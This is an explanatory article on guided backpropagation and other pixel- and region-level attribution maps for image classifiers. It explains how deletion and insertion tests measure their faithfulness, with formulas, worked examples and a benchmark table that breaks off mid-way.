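# Guided backpropagation and deletion tests: pixel-level against region-level attribution

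## Attribution maps and the deletion test

Guided backpropagation scores every pixel of an image by how much it seems to matter to a neural network's classification of the image. It is one of dozens of such methods, known by names like feature attribution, pixel attribution and saliency mapping. People use them to look for the evidence behind a single prediction, such as the part of a photograph that led the network to classify it as "goldfish". A common way to compare the methods is the deletion test, which removes the pixels a method ranks highest and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. In several benchmarks on convolutional networks, confidence falls much faster with guided backpropagation than with methods such as Grad-CAM, which highlight whole areas of the picture. Whether guided backpropagation gives the better explanation is harder to judge, because that depends on details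 of how both the maps and the test work.

### From pixels to a class probability

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one number per class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size in this literature, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) writes $m(\mathbf{x})_c$ for the raw output of model $m$ on image $\mathbf{x}$ for class $c$. These raw outputs, called logits, can be any real numbers. A softmax function usually turns them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and people read the results as class probabilities. Because of that division, the probability of "goldfish" can fall when the goldfish logit goes down or when the logit of another class goes up.

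Most of the networks in the deletion-test literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. Each layer has many filters and produces one feature map per filter. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) typically follows, keeping positive numbers and setting negative ones to zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Pooling layers between convolutional layers shrink the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In VGG-16, an older network still used in many of these comparisons, the feature maps at the last convolutional layer are 14 by 14.

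The gradient of a class score contains one partial derivative for each input value, which is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one pass from the output back to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, used the unmodified gradient as a map of what mattered in an image, a method now usually called vanilla gradient. Guided backpropagation runs the same backward pass but blocks more of the signal at each ReLU.

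A gradient map can disagree with a deletion test because a derivative describes very small changes, while deleting a pixel is often a large one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The slope there is about 0.034, so a gradient method would score the input as nearly irrelevant, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from about 0.993 to 0.

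An attribution map is an array the size of the image that scores each pixel's importance to the model's output. Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of the model, the image and the class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog should have one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Methods that work on colour channels produce three scores per pixel, which the user merges by taking the average or the largest absolute value.

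### Pixel-level and region-level maps

A pixel-level map is an attribution map whose scores can differ sharply from one pixel to the next. Vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation both produce maps of this kind, which tend to look like a speckled line drawing. In a region-level map, neighbouring pixels share a score or have scores smoothed over patches, superpixels or coarse feature-map cells, and the result looks more like a weather map. Five region-level methods come up again and again:

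- For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add the weighted maps, set negative sums to zero and stretch the small grid over the image.
- For LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random sets of them, and fit a linear model whose weights become the superpixels' scores.
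- Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, slides a grey patch over the image and scores each place by how much the class probability falls when the patch covers it.
- For RISE, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by thousands of random masks, each a 7 by 7 grid of on-off cells smoothly enlarged to image size, and average the masks with weights given by the class probability that survives under each.
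- For XRAI, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, add up a pixel-level map inside many overlapping segments of the image and rank the segments by attribution per unit of area.

All five methods return an array the size of the image, but the arrays differ in how much separate information they hold. A Grad-CAM map on VGG-16 starts as 14 × 14 = 196 numbers and is enlarged to 50,176 pixels. A LIME map may start with fewer still. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses 50 superpixels for LIME and describes giving each superpixel's score to every pixel in it. RISE scores vary a little from pixel to pixel because the method shifts its enlarged masks by random amounts, but a RISE map also has little real detail finer than a mask cell.

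There are arguments for both resolutions. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their own method, Grad-CAM, can find the cat in a picture, but its map is too coarse to make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, whereas a fine map can pick out the stripes. They went on to multiply the two kinds of map together. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applied XRAI to phone screens, likewise warns that summarising by region may drop important details.

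Kapishnikov and colleagues argue, by contrast, that scores for individual pixels are often too unreliable to use one by one. They use a toy image with two pixels to show this. The output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127. At every other point on a coarse grid it is a random value below 0.5, and a smooth surface connects the points. Both pixels are essential at the peak, but integrated gradients, a pixel-level method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, can give one of them a score of zero because the path crosses parts of the surface unrelated to the peak. Sums over larger areas were more reliable in their examples. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixel scores for the class "cat" were a mixture of positive and negative everywhere, but their sum was positive inside the cat's bounding box and negative inside the dog's.

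### Faithfulness, and why nobody has the answer key

Both camps want faithful attribution maps. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used for its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its distinction between faithfulness and plausibility applies just as well to images. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, even if it is wrong about the model. This kind of error is easy to miss because a wrong explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would soon make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model decided.

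A person can check a classifier's label, such as "goldfish", by looking at the photograph, but no one can check an attribution map this way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Christoph Molnar reaches the same conclusion in *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, after running three methods on a picture of a bowl of ramen. One map suggests that the network relied on the eggs and the chopsticks, another that it relied on the shape of the bowl and some ingredients, and Molnar has no way to tell which is correct.

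Many datasets come with bounding boxes, so one can check whether an attribution map's highest scores fall inside the box around the object. Agreement with the box is evidence that the map is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road under them, a faithful map must highlight the road, and it will score worse against the car's bounding box as a result.

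Researchers can come close to knowing the correct attribution if they construct the data themselves. Gevaert and colleagues describe a design by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects into background scenes and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene, so they knew where the relevant pixels were. In text classification, Sarpong and Commey report a protocol in which researchers plant a known shortcut word in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. These designs are valuable, but each depends on its own specially made data, and there is no reference map for an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph.

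The remaining option is to intervene on the input. An attribution map is in effect a prediction that some pixels matter more to the model than others. If the prediction is correct, removing the high-scoring pixels should change the output a lot, and removing the low-scoring ones should change it little. Jacovi and Goldberg classify such erasure tests under what they call the linearity assumption, which they do not endorse. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The two-pixel image shows how this assumption can fail, because removing either pixel alone does about as much damage as removing both, which two independent contributions cannot reproduce.

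### The deletion test step by step

The procedure needs only the image, the finished map and the ability to run the classifier.

1. Choose the class $c$ to explain, normally the one the model ranks first, and sort the pixels by their score in the attribution map, highest first.
2. Run the intact image through the model and record the probability $p_0$ of class $c$.
3. Take the next batch of pixels in the order and overwrite them with a replacement value, for example black.
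4. Run the altered image and record the new probability $p_k$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, leaving the earlier pixels overwritten, until the whole image is gone or some stopping point is reached.
6. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and so does the map, which the tester computes once on the intact image and does not update as pixels disappear. With $K$ equal batches that together cover the image, and straight lines between the recorded points, the area is

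$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A lower score means a faster fall, and the convention is to read it as a better map. Here is an invented example with five batches and two maps for the same image:

| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Probability, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

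For map A, the averages over the five intervals are 0.60, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. They sum to 0.91, and dividing by five gives a deletion score of 0.182. For map B, the averages are 0.85, 0.725, 0.50, 0.225 and 0.05, which sum to 2.35 and give a score of 0.47. Map A's score is much lower, and therefore better. About two-thirds of the area under map A's curve comes from the first interval, where five batches are too few to trace the curve accurately. If the probability had already dropped to 0.30 after 2% of the pixels, the straight line from 0.90 to 0.30 would miss that early drop and the score would be too high.

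Papers differ in how they calculate a score from the curve. Gevaert and colleagues take the plain mean of the outputs after each removal, excluding the output for the intact image. In this example, that would give 0.092 for map A and 0.38 for map B. Others measure the area above the curve, so that higher is better. Each formula ranks the two maps in the same order here, but scores from different papers can't be safely compared without checking the formulas.

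### Where the test came from

The ancestor of the test appears in work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network in such a way that the total stays constant from layer to layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, flipped the values of black-and-white pixels one at a time. In the same year an overlapping team, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs and made it into a general measure. They took locations in order of their score, "most relevant first", and at each one replaced a 9 by 9 tile of pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. They stopped after 100 tiles, by which point 15.7% of the image was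 gone. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average loss of the class score relative to the intact image:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(\mathbf{x}^{(0)}) - f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps, $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of them, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. Maps A and B above would get 0.67 and 0.43.

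Samek and colleagues ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, repeating the random replacement ten times, and compared LRP with gradient maps and with deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation. LRP came first on all three datasets and deconvolution second. Gradient maps did badly, and on one dataset of scenes they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues gave two explanations. One is that a partial derivative measures which change would make the image more or less like a car, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. The other is that the classifier had learned from a different collection of scenes, so the derivatives described its behaviour in a part of image space where it hadn't been properly trained. Whichever explanation is right, the result shows that a pixel-level map does not necessarily do well when the tester removes tiles.

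Three years later, Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the test that most people now mean by "deletion". They ranked single pixels by importance, set them to zero in that order, a fixed number at a time, until none were left, and took the area under the probability curve. They also added a counterpart, the insertion test, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, most important first. Its score is also the area under the probability curve, but here a higher score is better, since a good map should let the model recognise the object after only a few pixels are restored.

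Gevaert and colleagues note that inserting the $k$ most important of $d$ pixels gives the same image as deleting the $d-k$ least important ones. If both tests use the same replacement value, the insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve for the reverse pixel order, read from right to left. Petsiuk and colleagues instead used a blurred image for insertion and a constant value for deletion. They chose blur for insertion because sharp-edged fragments on a plain canvas can introduce spurious evidence; they suggest that an oval patch might be mistaken for a balloon. They chose a constant for deletion because a good classifier fills in small blurred spots from their surroundings, and in this test "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible".

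Their results on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, indicate the usual range of scores. RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, LIME 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion with a sliding window 0.142 and 0.662. The methods rank in the same order on both tests, as they did on VGG-16. This comparison set the standard form of the test but included only region-level methods, so it did not show how a speckled pixel-level ranking would score against a smooth one.

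Insertion and deletion have since become the most popular measures of faithfulness for attribution maps, according to *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024). They take little compute and need no human annotation. Papers on new methods still routinely report them, including *Learn to Rank* (2026) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

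### What the tester has to choose

The six steps leave a good deal open, and published tests fill the gaps differently.

- The removal unit, meaning what one deletion step removes. Petsiuk and colleagues rank and remove single pixels, and Samek and colleagues square tiles. Gevaert and colleagues include a variant that averages the map within the segments of an image and removes whole segments.
- The step size and the stopping point. Petsiuk and colleagues carry on to an empty image. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15%, because an image with more missing than that looks less and less like anything in the training data. When two curves cross, the stopping point can decide which map wins.
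- The replacement value, which many papers call the baseline. Black, the mean colour, blur and random noise are all common, and *Learn to Rank* reports its scores for the first three separately. Picard and colleagues found that the choice can reorder the methods under test.
- Probability or logit. Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability after the softmax, which also moves when other classes gain or lose. Gevaert and colleagues record the logit of the class alone.
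- The sign of the scores. Some maps contain negative values for evidence against the class. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports the tests both ways, once with pixels in order of absolute size and once with positive evidence only.
- Ties. The ordering that Samek and colleagues define requires each location to have a strictly higher score than the next one. A LIME map has thousands of pixels with identical scores, and the definition does not settle which of them go first.

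### Does a fast drop show that the map is faithful?

Petsiuk and colleagues justify the deletion test by arguing that removing the cause of a model's decision must change the decision. If deleting the top 3% of pixels in one ranking destroys the prediction, but another ranking requires 30%, the first apparently places the pixels that caused the decision near the top, while the second mixes them with pixels that did not matter.

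Recent comparisons between fine and coarse maps tend to treat a lower deletion score as a sign that a map better identifies the evidence that affects the output. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) makes this inference for a new method with finer detail than the Grad-CAM family. The method had a deletion score of 0.164 on a set of bird photographs, against 0.409 for the best of the coarser methods. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, covered the outline of the birds best but had a deletion score of 0.426.

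In the deletion test, a map's ranking of pixels determines the shape of the deleted area as well as its location. A region-level map of a bird removes a solid patch, roughly what the network would see if something stood in front of the bird. A pixel-level map of the same bird removes thousands of separate dots and leaves a pattern of sharp specks that no camera produces. The classifier may respond very differently to the two images even if they are missing the same number of pixels, for reasons that have little to do with which content is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues knew of this problem when they designed RISE. They wrote that masking pixels independently may cause adversarial effects, in which slight changes to pixel values swing the model's confidence, and this is one reason they built their masks from a 7 by 7 grid. Their deletion test has no such protection, because the map under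 evaluation determines the mask.

A low deletion score for guided backpropagation therefore has at least two possible explanations. The network may have relied on the top-ranked pixels, or the drop in its output may be a mask artefact, caused by the pattern of removal rather than the loss of content. The score alone does not distinguish between the two.

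## How guided backpropagation scores each pixel

Deciding between those two explanations requires knowing how guided backpropagation orders the pixels. At each ReLU in the backward pass, it applies the blocking rules of both vanilla gradient and the deconvolutional network, two older methods.

### The two parent methods

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* justifies vanilla gradient by starting from a linear model. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it well very close to one particular image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. During training, backpropagation normally stops before it reaches the pixels, because training doesn't adjust the image. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau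 and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, note that the attribution method carries the same computation through to the input.

The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, had a different purpose. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what pattern in an image had activated a given unit (one cell of a feature map) deep inside the network. They kept that unit's activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and sent the result back down to the pixels, with three operations per layer:

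1. Unpool. The forward pass records where the largest value in each max-pooling block was, and the backward pass puts the signal back in that place. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Rectify. Set negative values to zero. The feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either.
3. Filter. Apply the network's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.

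This procedure is nearly the same as taking a derivative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* shows that both use the flipped filter for a convolution and send the signal to the recorded position for max pooling. They differ only in how they treat a ReLU.

### The backward rule

Let $z$ be the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass. On the backward pass, let $s$ be the signal that arrives at the same ReLU from the layer above, and $r$ the signal that it passes on to the layer below. The three rules are

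$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{vanilla gradient:} \quad & r = s \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \\
\text{deconvnet:} \quad & r = s \cdot \mathbf{1}[s > 0] \\
\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad & r = s \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[s > 0]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Vanilla gradient blocks the signal at units that the image left switched off. The deconvnet ignores whether the unit was on and blocks negative signals, which come from units that push the output down. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in both cases.

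In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two rules to visualise a network they had built without max pooling. The network therefore had no switches, so a deconvnet pass contained no information about the particular image. This did little harm in the lowest layers, where a unit responds to roughly one pattern. Higher units respond to many different patterns, and for them the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable picture. The forward condition $z > 0$ restores information about the image, because the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs depends on the image, as the switches did.

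"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" compares guided backpropagation with the deconvnet by visual inspection. After training, the researchers replaced the strided layers with 2 by 2 max pooling to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures. Clean pictures are a reasonable goal for a visualisation method, but they are not evidence of faithfulness, which the paper does not measure.

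### A network with three hidden units

A very small network is enough to show that the three rules give different answers. It has two inputs, $x = (2, 1)$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

with output $y = 2h_1 - h_2 + h_3$. On the forward pass, the numbers entering the ReLUs are 1, 3 and −1, so $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 3$, $h_3 = 0$ and $y = 2 - 3 + 0 = -1$. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at $y$. Each hidden unit receives that signal times its weight in $y$, which gives 2, −1 and 1.

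| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $z$ | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Signal from above $s$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Passed on by vanilla gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Passed on by deconvnet | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To get from the hidden units to the inputs, multiply each signal by the weights with which $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter that unit. These are $(1, -1)$ for $h_1$, $(1, 1)$ for $h_2$ and $(-1, 1)$ for $h_3$:

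$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{vanilla gradient:} \quad & 2(1,-1) - 1(1,1) + 0(-1,1) = (1,-3) \\
\text{deconvnet:} \quad & 2(1,-1) + 0(1,1) + 1(-1,1) = (1,-1) \\
\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad & 2(1,-1) + 0(1,1) + 0(-1,1) = (2,-2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the first of these is the derivative of $y$. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $y$ by 0.1, from −1 to −0.9, but the guided score of 2 implies a rise of 0.2. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers $y$ by 0.3, but the guided score again implies a rise of 0.2. The guided result is the derivative of a different function, $2h_1$, which is the network without $h_2$ and $h_3$. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, describing both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as computing an "imputed version" of the gradient.

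The change also affects the ranking. By absolute size, the gradient ranks $x_2$ well ahead of $x_1$, but the guided scores tie. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises $y$ by 3 and setting $x_1$ to zero raises it by 1, so ranking by gradient is better in this network. This example isn't evidence about real classifiers, but it shows that the extra blocking can discard information a deletion test would need.

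Two review articles criticize this loss. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, write that zeroing the negative gradients can hide inputs that count against the class, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) treats this as a clear drawback of both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. The example partly supports this criticism. Unit $h_2$ is active and lowers $y$, and any input that reaches $y$ only through $h_2$ gets a guided score of zero. But $x_2$ scores −2, because it lowers $h_1$, a unit that raises $y$. There is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels, so the last step of the backward pass can still produce negative scores.

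Ignoring negative signals may even be an advantage in a deletion test. Hidden activations are never negative, so when an active unit has a negative signal, reducing its activation toward zero would raise the class score, at least for small changes. If a ranking ignores such units, fewer of its early deletions should remove content that was lowering the class score.

### The rule applies at every ReLU

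Real networks have many ReLU layers, and guided backpropagation applies the blocking at each one. Kemal Erdem warns in *XAI Methods* (2022) against the common mistake of computing the ordinary gradient and then filtering the finished map. In the small network, keeping the positive part of the finished gradient would give $(1, 0)$ instead of $(2, -2)$. With more layers, the results can differ more, because a signal blocked at a higher layer never reaches the layers below, which can change the sign of the sums computed there.

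*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, describes a pixel as prominent only if some path connects it to the output along which every unit is active and every partial derivative is positive. This is a helpful rough picture, but the standard rule checks the total signal at each unit rather than each path separately. If an active unit receives +3 from one unit above and −2 from another, it passes on +1, so the negative path reduces the signal but does not block it. If the second contribution were −4, the total would be −1 and the unit would pass on nothing, even if a fully positive path ran through it.

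### Why the map has full resolution and looks like an edge drawing

The backward pass goes through every layer back to the input, so it returns to the input's full resolution and produces one number for each input value. At a convolution, each unit's signal spreads over the patch of the layer below that its filter covered. At max pooling, the signal returns to the position of the largest value. Grad-CAM's map is coarse because its backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer.

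Guided backpropagation gives each pixel its own score, but pixels under the same filter share that filter's signal, so their scores are not independent. Neighbouring scores can still differ sharply because a filter often has positive and negative weights side by side.

The look of the map follows from the last step of the pass. In a network that opens with a convolution and a ReLU, the map is a sum of copies of the first-layer filters:

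$$M = \sum_{k}\sum_{p} r_{k,p}\, F_k^{(p)},$$

where $F_k^{(p)}$ is filter $k$ placed at position $p$ of the image and $r_{k,p}$ is the signal that its ReLU passed down. The small network has the same form, with $2(1,-1)$ as its only surviving term. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Visual Explainability*, a set of lecture slides, show that first-layer filters mostly respond to oriented edges, colour blobs and textures, and that these look similar across architectures. In guided backpropagation, every $r_{k,p}$ is zero or positive, and it can be positive only where filter $k$ responded to the image. An edge filter therefore appears in the map only where the photograph has a matching edge, and always with light and dark on the correct sides. On a plain blue sky most edge filters are off, and the map stays almost empty.

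With vanilla gradient, $r_{k,p}$ can have either sign. The same edge filter may appear with its original sign at one position and the opposite sign at the next, and the overlapping copies mix into speckle. Depth makes this worse. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that gradients in deep ReLU networks become less correlated as depth increases, until they resemble white noise. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that guided maps also contain many more pixels with a score of exactly zero. On a screen, these pixels form a clean, flat background.

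Springenberg and colleagues found that their network developed the usual edge-like filters only in its third layer, so edge detectors are not always in the first. The general point still holds, because the units that remain in the pass at any depth are ones the image activated. This is also the starting point for a theory that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, regardless of the network's prediction.

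### From three colour channels to one ranking

Guided backpropagation has no rule for merging a pixel's three colour scores into one, so whoever runs the deletion test must choose one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* takes the largest absolute value among the three channels. *There and Back Again* (2020), which covers merging channels in general, also considers a plain sum and the option of dropping negative values first. The saliency library from Google's PAIR team has one function that ignores the sign of the scores and another that keeps it. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, lets the user display all values, only positive values, only negative values, or absolute values.

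How much can this matter? Here are three invented pixels:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Sum | Sum of positive parts | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| R | −0.9, −0.2, 0.0 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Ranking the pixels by the sum or by the positive parts gives the order Q, P, R. The largest absolute value gives the reverse order, R, P, Q, and the sum of absolute values puts P first. A deletion test would therefore remove different pixels depending on the score used, even though the backward pass was identical.

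Whether to use the absolute value of each score or only its positive part depends on what a negative score means. *Saliency Maps* explains that, for gradients, a positive value at a pixel means that a higher colour value would raise the prediction, and a negative value means that it would lower it. Darkening a black cat on snow may well raise the network's prediction of "cat", so the cat's own pixels can have negative scores. Absolute values treat these pixels as important, while the positive part discards them. This is a good argument for absolute values in photographs, where objects can be lighter or darker than their surroundings. With handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign has a more consistent meaning and may be worth keeping.

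Researchers do not always report which rule they used to merge the channels. Kowsar and colleagues state in their implementation notes that they rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, but not how they merge the channels. The merging rule can reverse the order of the pixels, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

### Networks without ReLUs

Guided backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, so in a network without ReLUs it gives the ordinary gradient. A large share of image classifiers now have no ReLUs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, as the activation function of the most advanced transformers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. GELU multiplies its input by a probability, $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.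 The same paper reports that using GELU in a convolutional network did not change its accuracy, so convolutional networks may lack ReLUs too. Among the models in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, another smooth function, and ResNet101 uses ReLUs throughout. MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks, so guided backpropagation would modify the gradient only in the ReLU stages.

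Software may not warn the user when it finds no ReLUs to modify. Captum's source code searches the model for ReLU modules and attaches the extra blocking to those. If it finds none, it still returns a map labeled guided backpropagation, but the map is the vanilla gradient. It also misses ReLUs written as function calls instead of modules, which the documentation does warn about. When Kowsar and colleagues ran guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient on two transformers, the insertion and deletion scores of the two methods were the same to three decimals.

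The rule can be adapted to GELU, but this requires choices that ReLU does not, such as whether to block negative signals before or after multiplying by the derivative. The order makes no difference for a ReLU because its derivative is either 0 or 1, and Captum's code multiplies first. *Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions* (2024) notes that the derivatives of GELU and SiLU can fall below zero and rise above one. Suppose a GELU has forward input $z = -1$, where its derivative is about −0.083, and receives a signal of $s = -2$ from above. If the adapted rule blocks negative signals before multiplying, it passes on nothing. If it multiplies first and then blocks negative results, it passes on about +0.17.

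*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) modifies the backward pass differently, replacing the derivative of GELU with a soft gate, $\Phi(z/\tau)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and opens more gradually as $\tau$ grows. At $z = -1$ and $\tau = 1$, the gate lets through about 16% of the signal. This method isn't a version of guided backpropagation for transformers, because it doesn't block negative signals. Even a rule that did would act in few places, because a standard transformer block has only one such activation function, in the part after the attention step.

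### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph, whereas Grad-CAM separated the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the two kinds of map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

The coarse map comes first. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, $Z$ the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ the logit of class $c$. Then

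$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The second step enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the image, and the third multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation scores $G$:

$$\text{Guided Grad-CAM}_{ij} = G_{ij} \cdot \text{enlarge}(L^c)_{ij}.$$

If $G$ still has its three colour channels, each channel is multiplied by the same Grad-CAM value. That value is never negative, so it cannot flip the sign of a guided score, but it can change the ranking of pixels a good deal. For example, suppose a pixel on the dog has a guided score of 0.8 and a Grad-CAM value of 0.2 for "cat", while a pixel on the cat has a guided score of 0.5 and a Grad-CAM value of 0.9. The products are 0.16 and 0.45, so the cat's pixel now ranks higher. Wherever the Grad-CAM value is zero, the product is also zero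 and the fine detail disappears.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet as the fine map. The results were similar, but the deconvnet pictures had artefacts and were generally noisier, so they chose guided backpropagation. They enlarged the coarse map by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Captum defaults to nearest-neighbour enlargement, which turns each cell of a 14 by 14 map into a 16 by 16 pixel square with a single value. Guided scores then jump by a constant factor at the edges of the squares, so a deletion test with the default settings may remove pixels in a different order from one that follows the original paper.

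The product of the guided scores and the Grad-CAM map has the same weakness that Abhishek and Kamath criticise in guided backpropagation, and the ReLU in the formula for $L^c$ also discards some evidence against the class. The product is still a pixel-level map, because the guided scores determine how pixels rank within the area that Grad-CAM highlights.

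## What deletion tests report for guided backpropagation

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar and colleagues, compares eleven attribution methods on three models, using ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. On ImageNet, with a standard convolutional network, guided backpropagation's deletion score is about a third of Grad-CAM's. Some of the other methods do better than guided backpropagation on this test, and Grad-CAM beats it on some of the datasets.

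### Eleven methods on ResNet-50

For the ImageNet part, Kowsar and colleagues drew 5,000 validation images at random and scored only those that the model classified correctly. They computed six measures, including the deletion and insertion scores. They do not state which replacement value they used for deletion. These are the results for ResNet-50, sorted by deletion score:

| Method | Area that shares one score | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
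|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | pixel | 0.038 | 0.279 |
| Blur IG | pixel | 0.049 | 0.259 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | pixel | 0.055 | 0.320 |
| Guided backpropagation | pixel | 0.056 | 0.368 |
| IG + SmoothGrad | pixel | 0.058 | 0.501 |
| IG-IDGI | pixel | 0.063 | 0.377 |
| Occlusion | 10 × 10 square | 0.073 | 0.248 |
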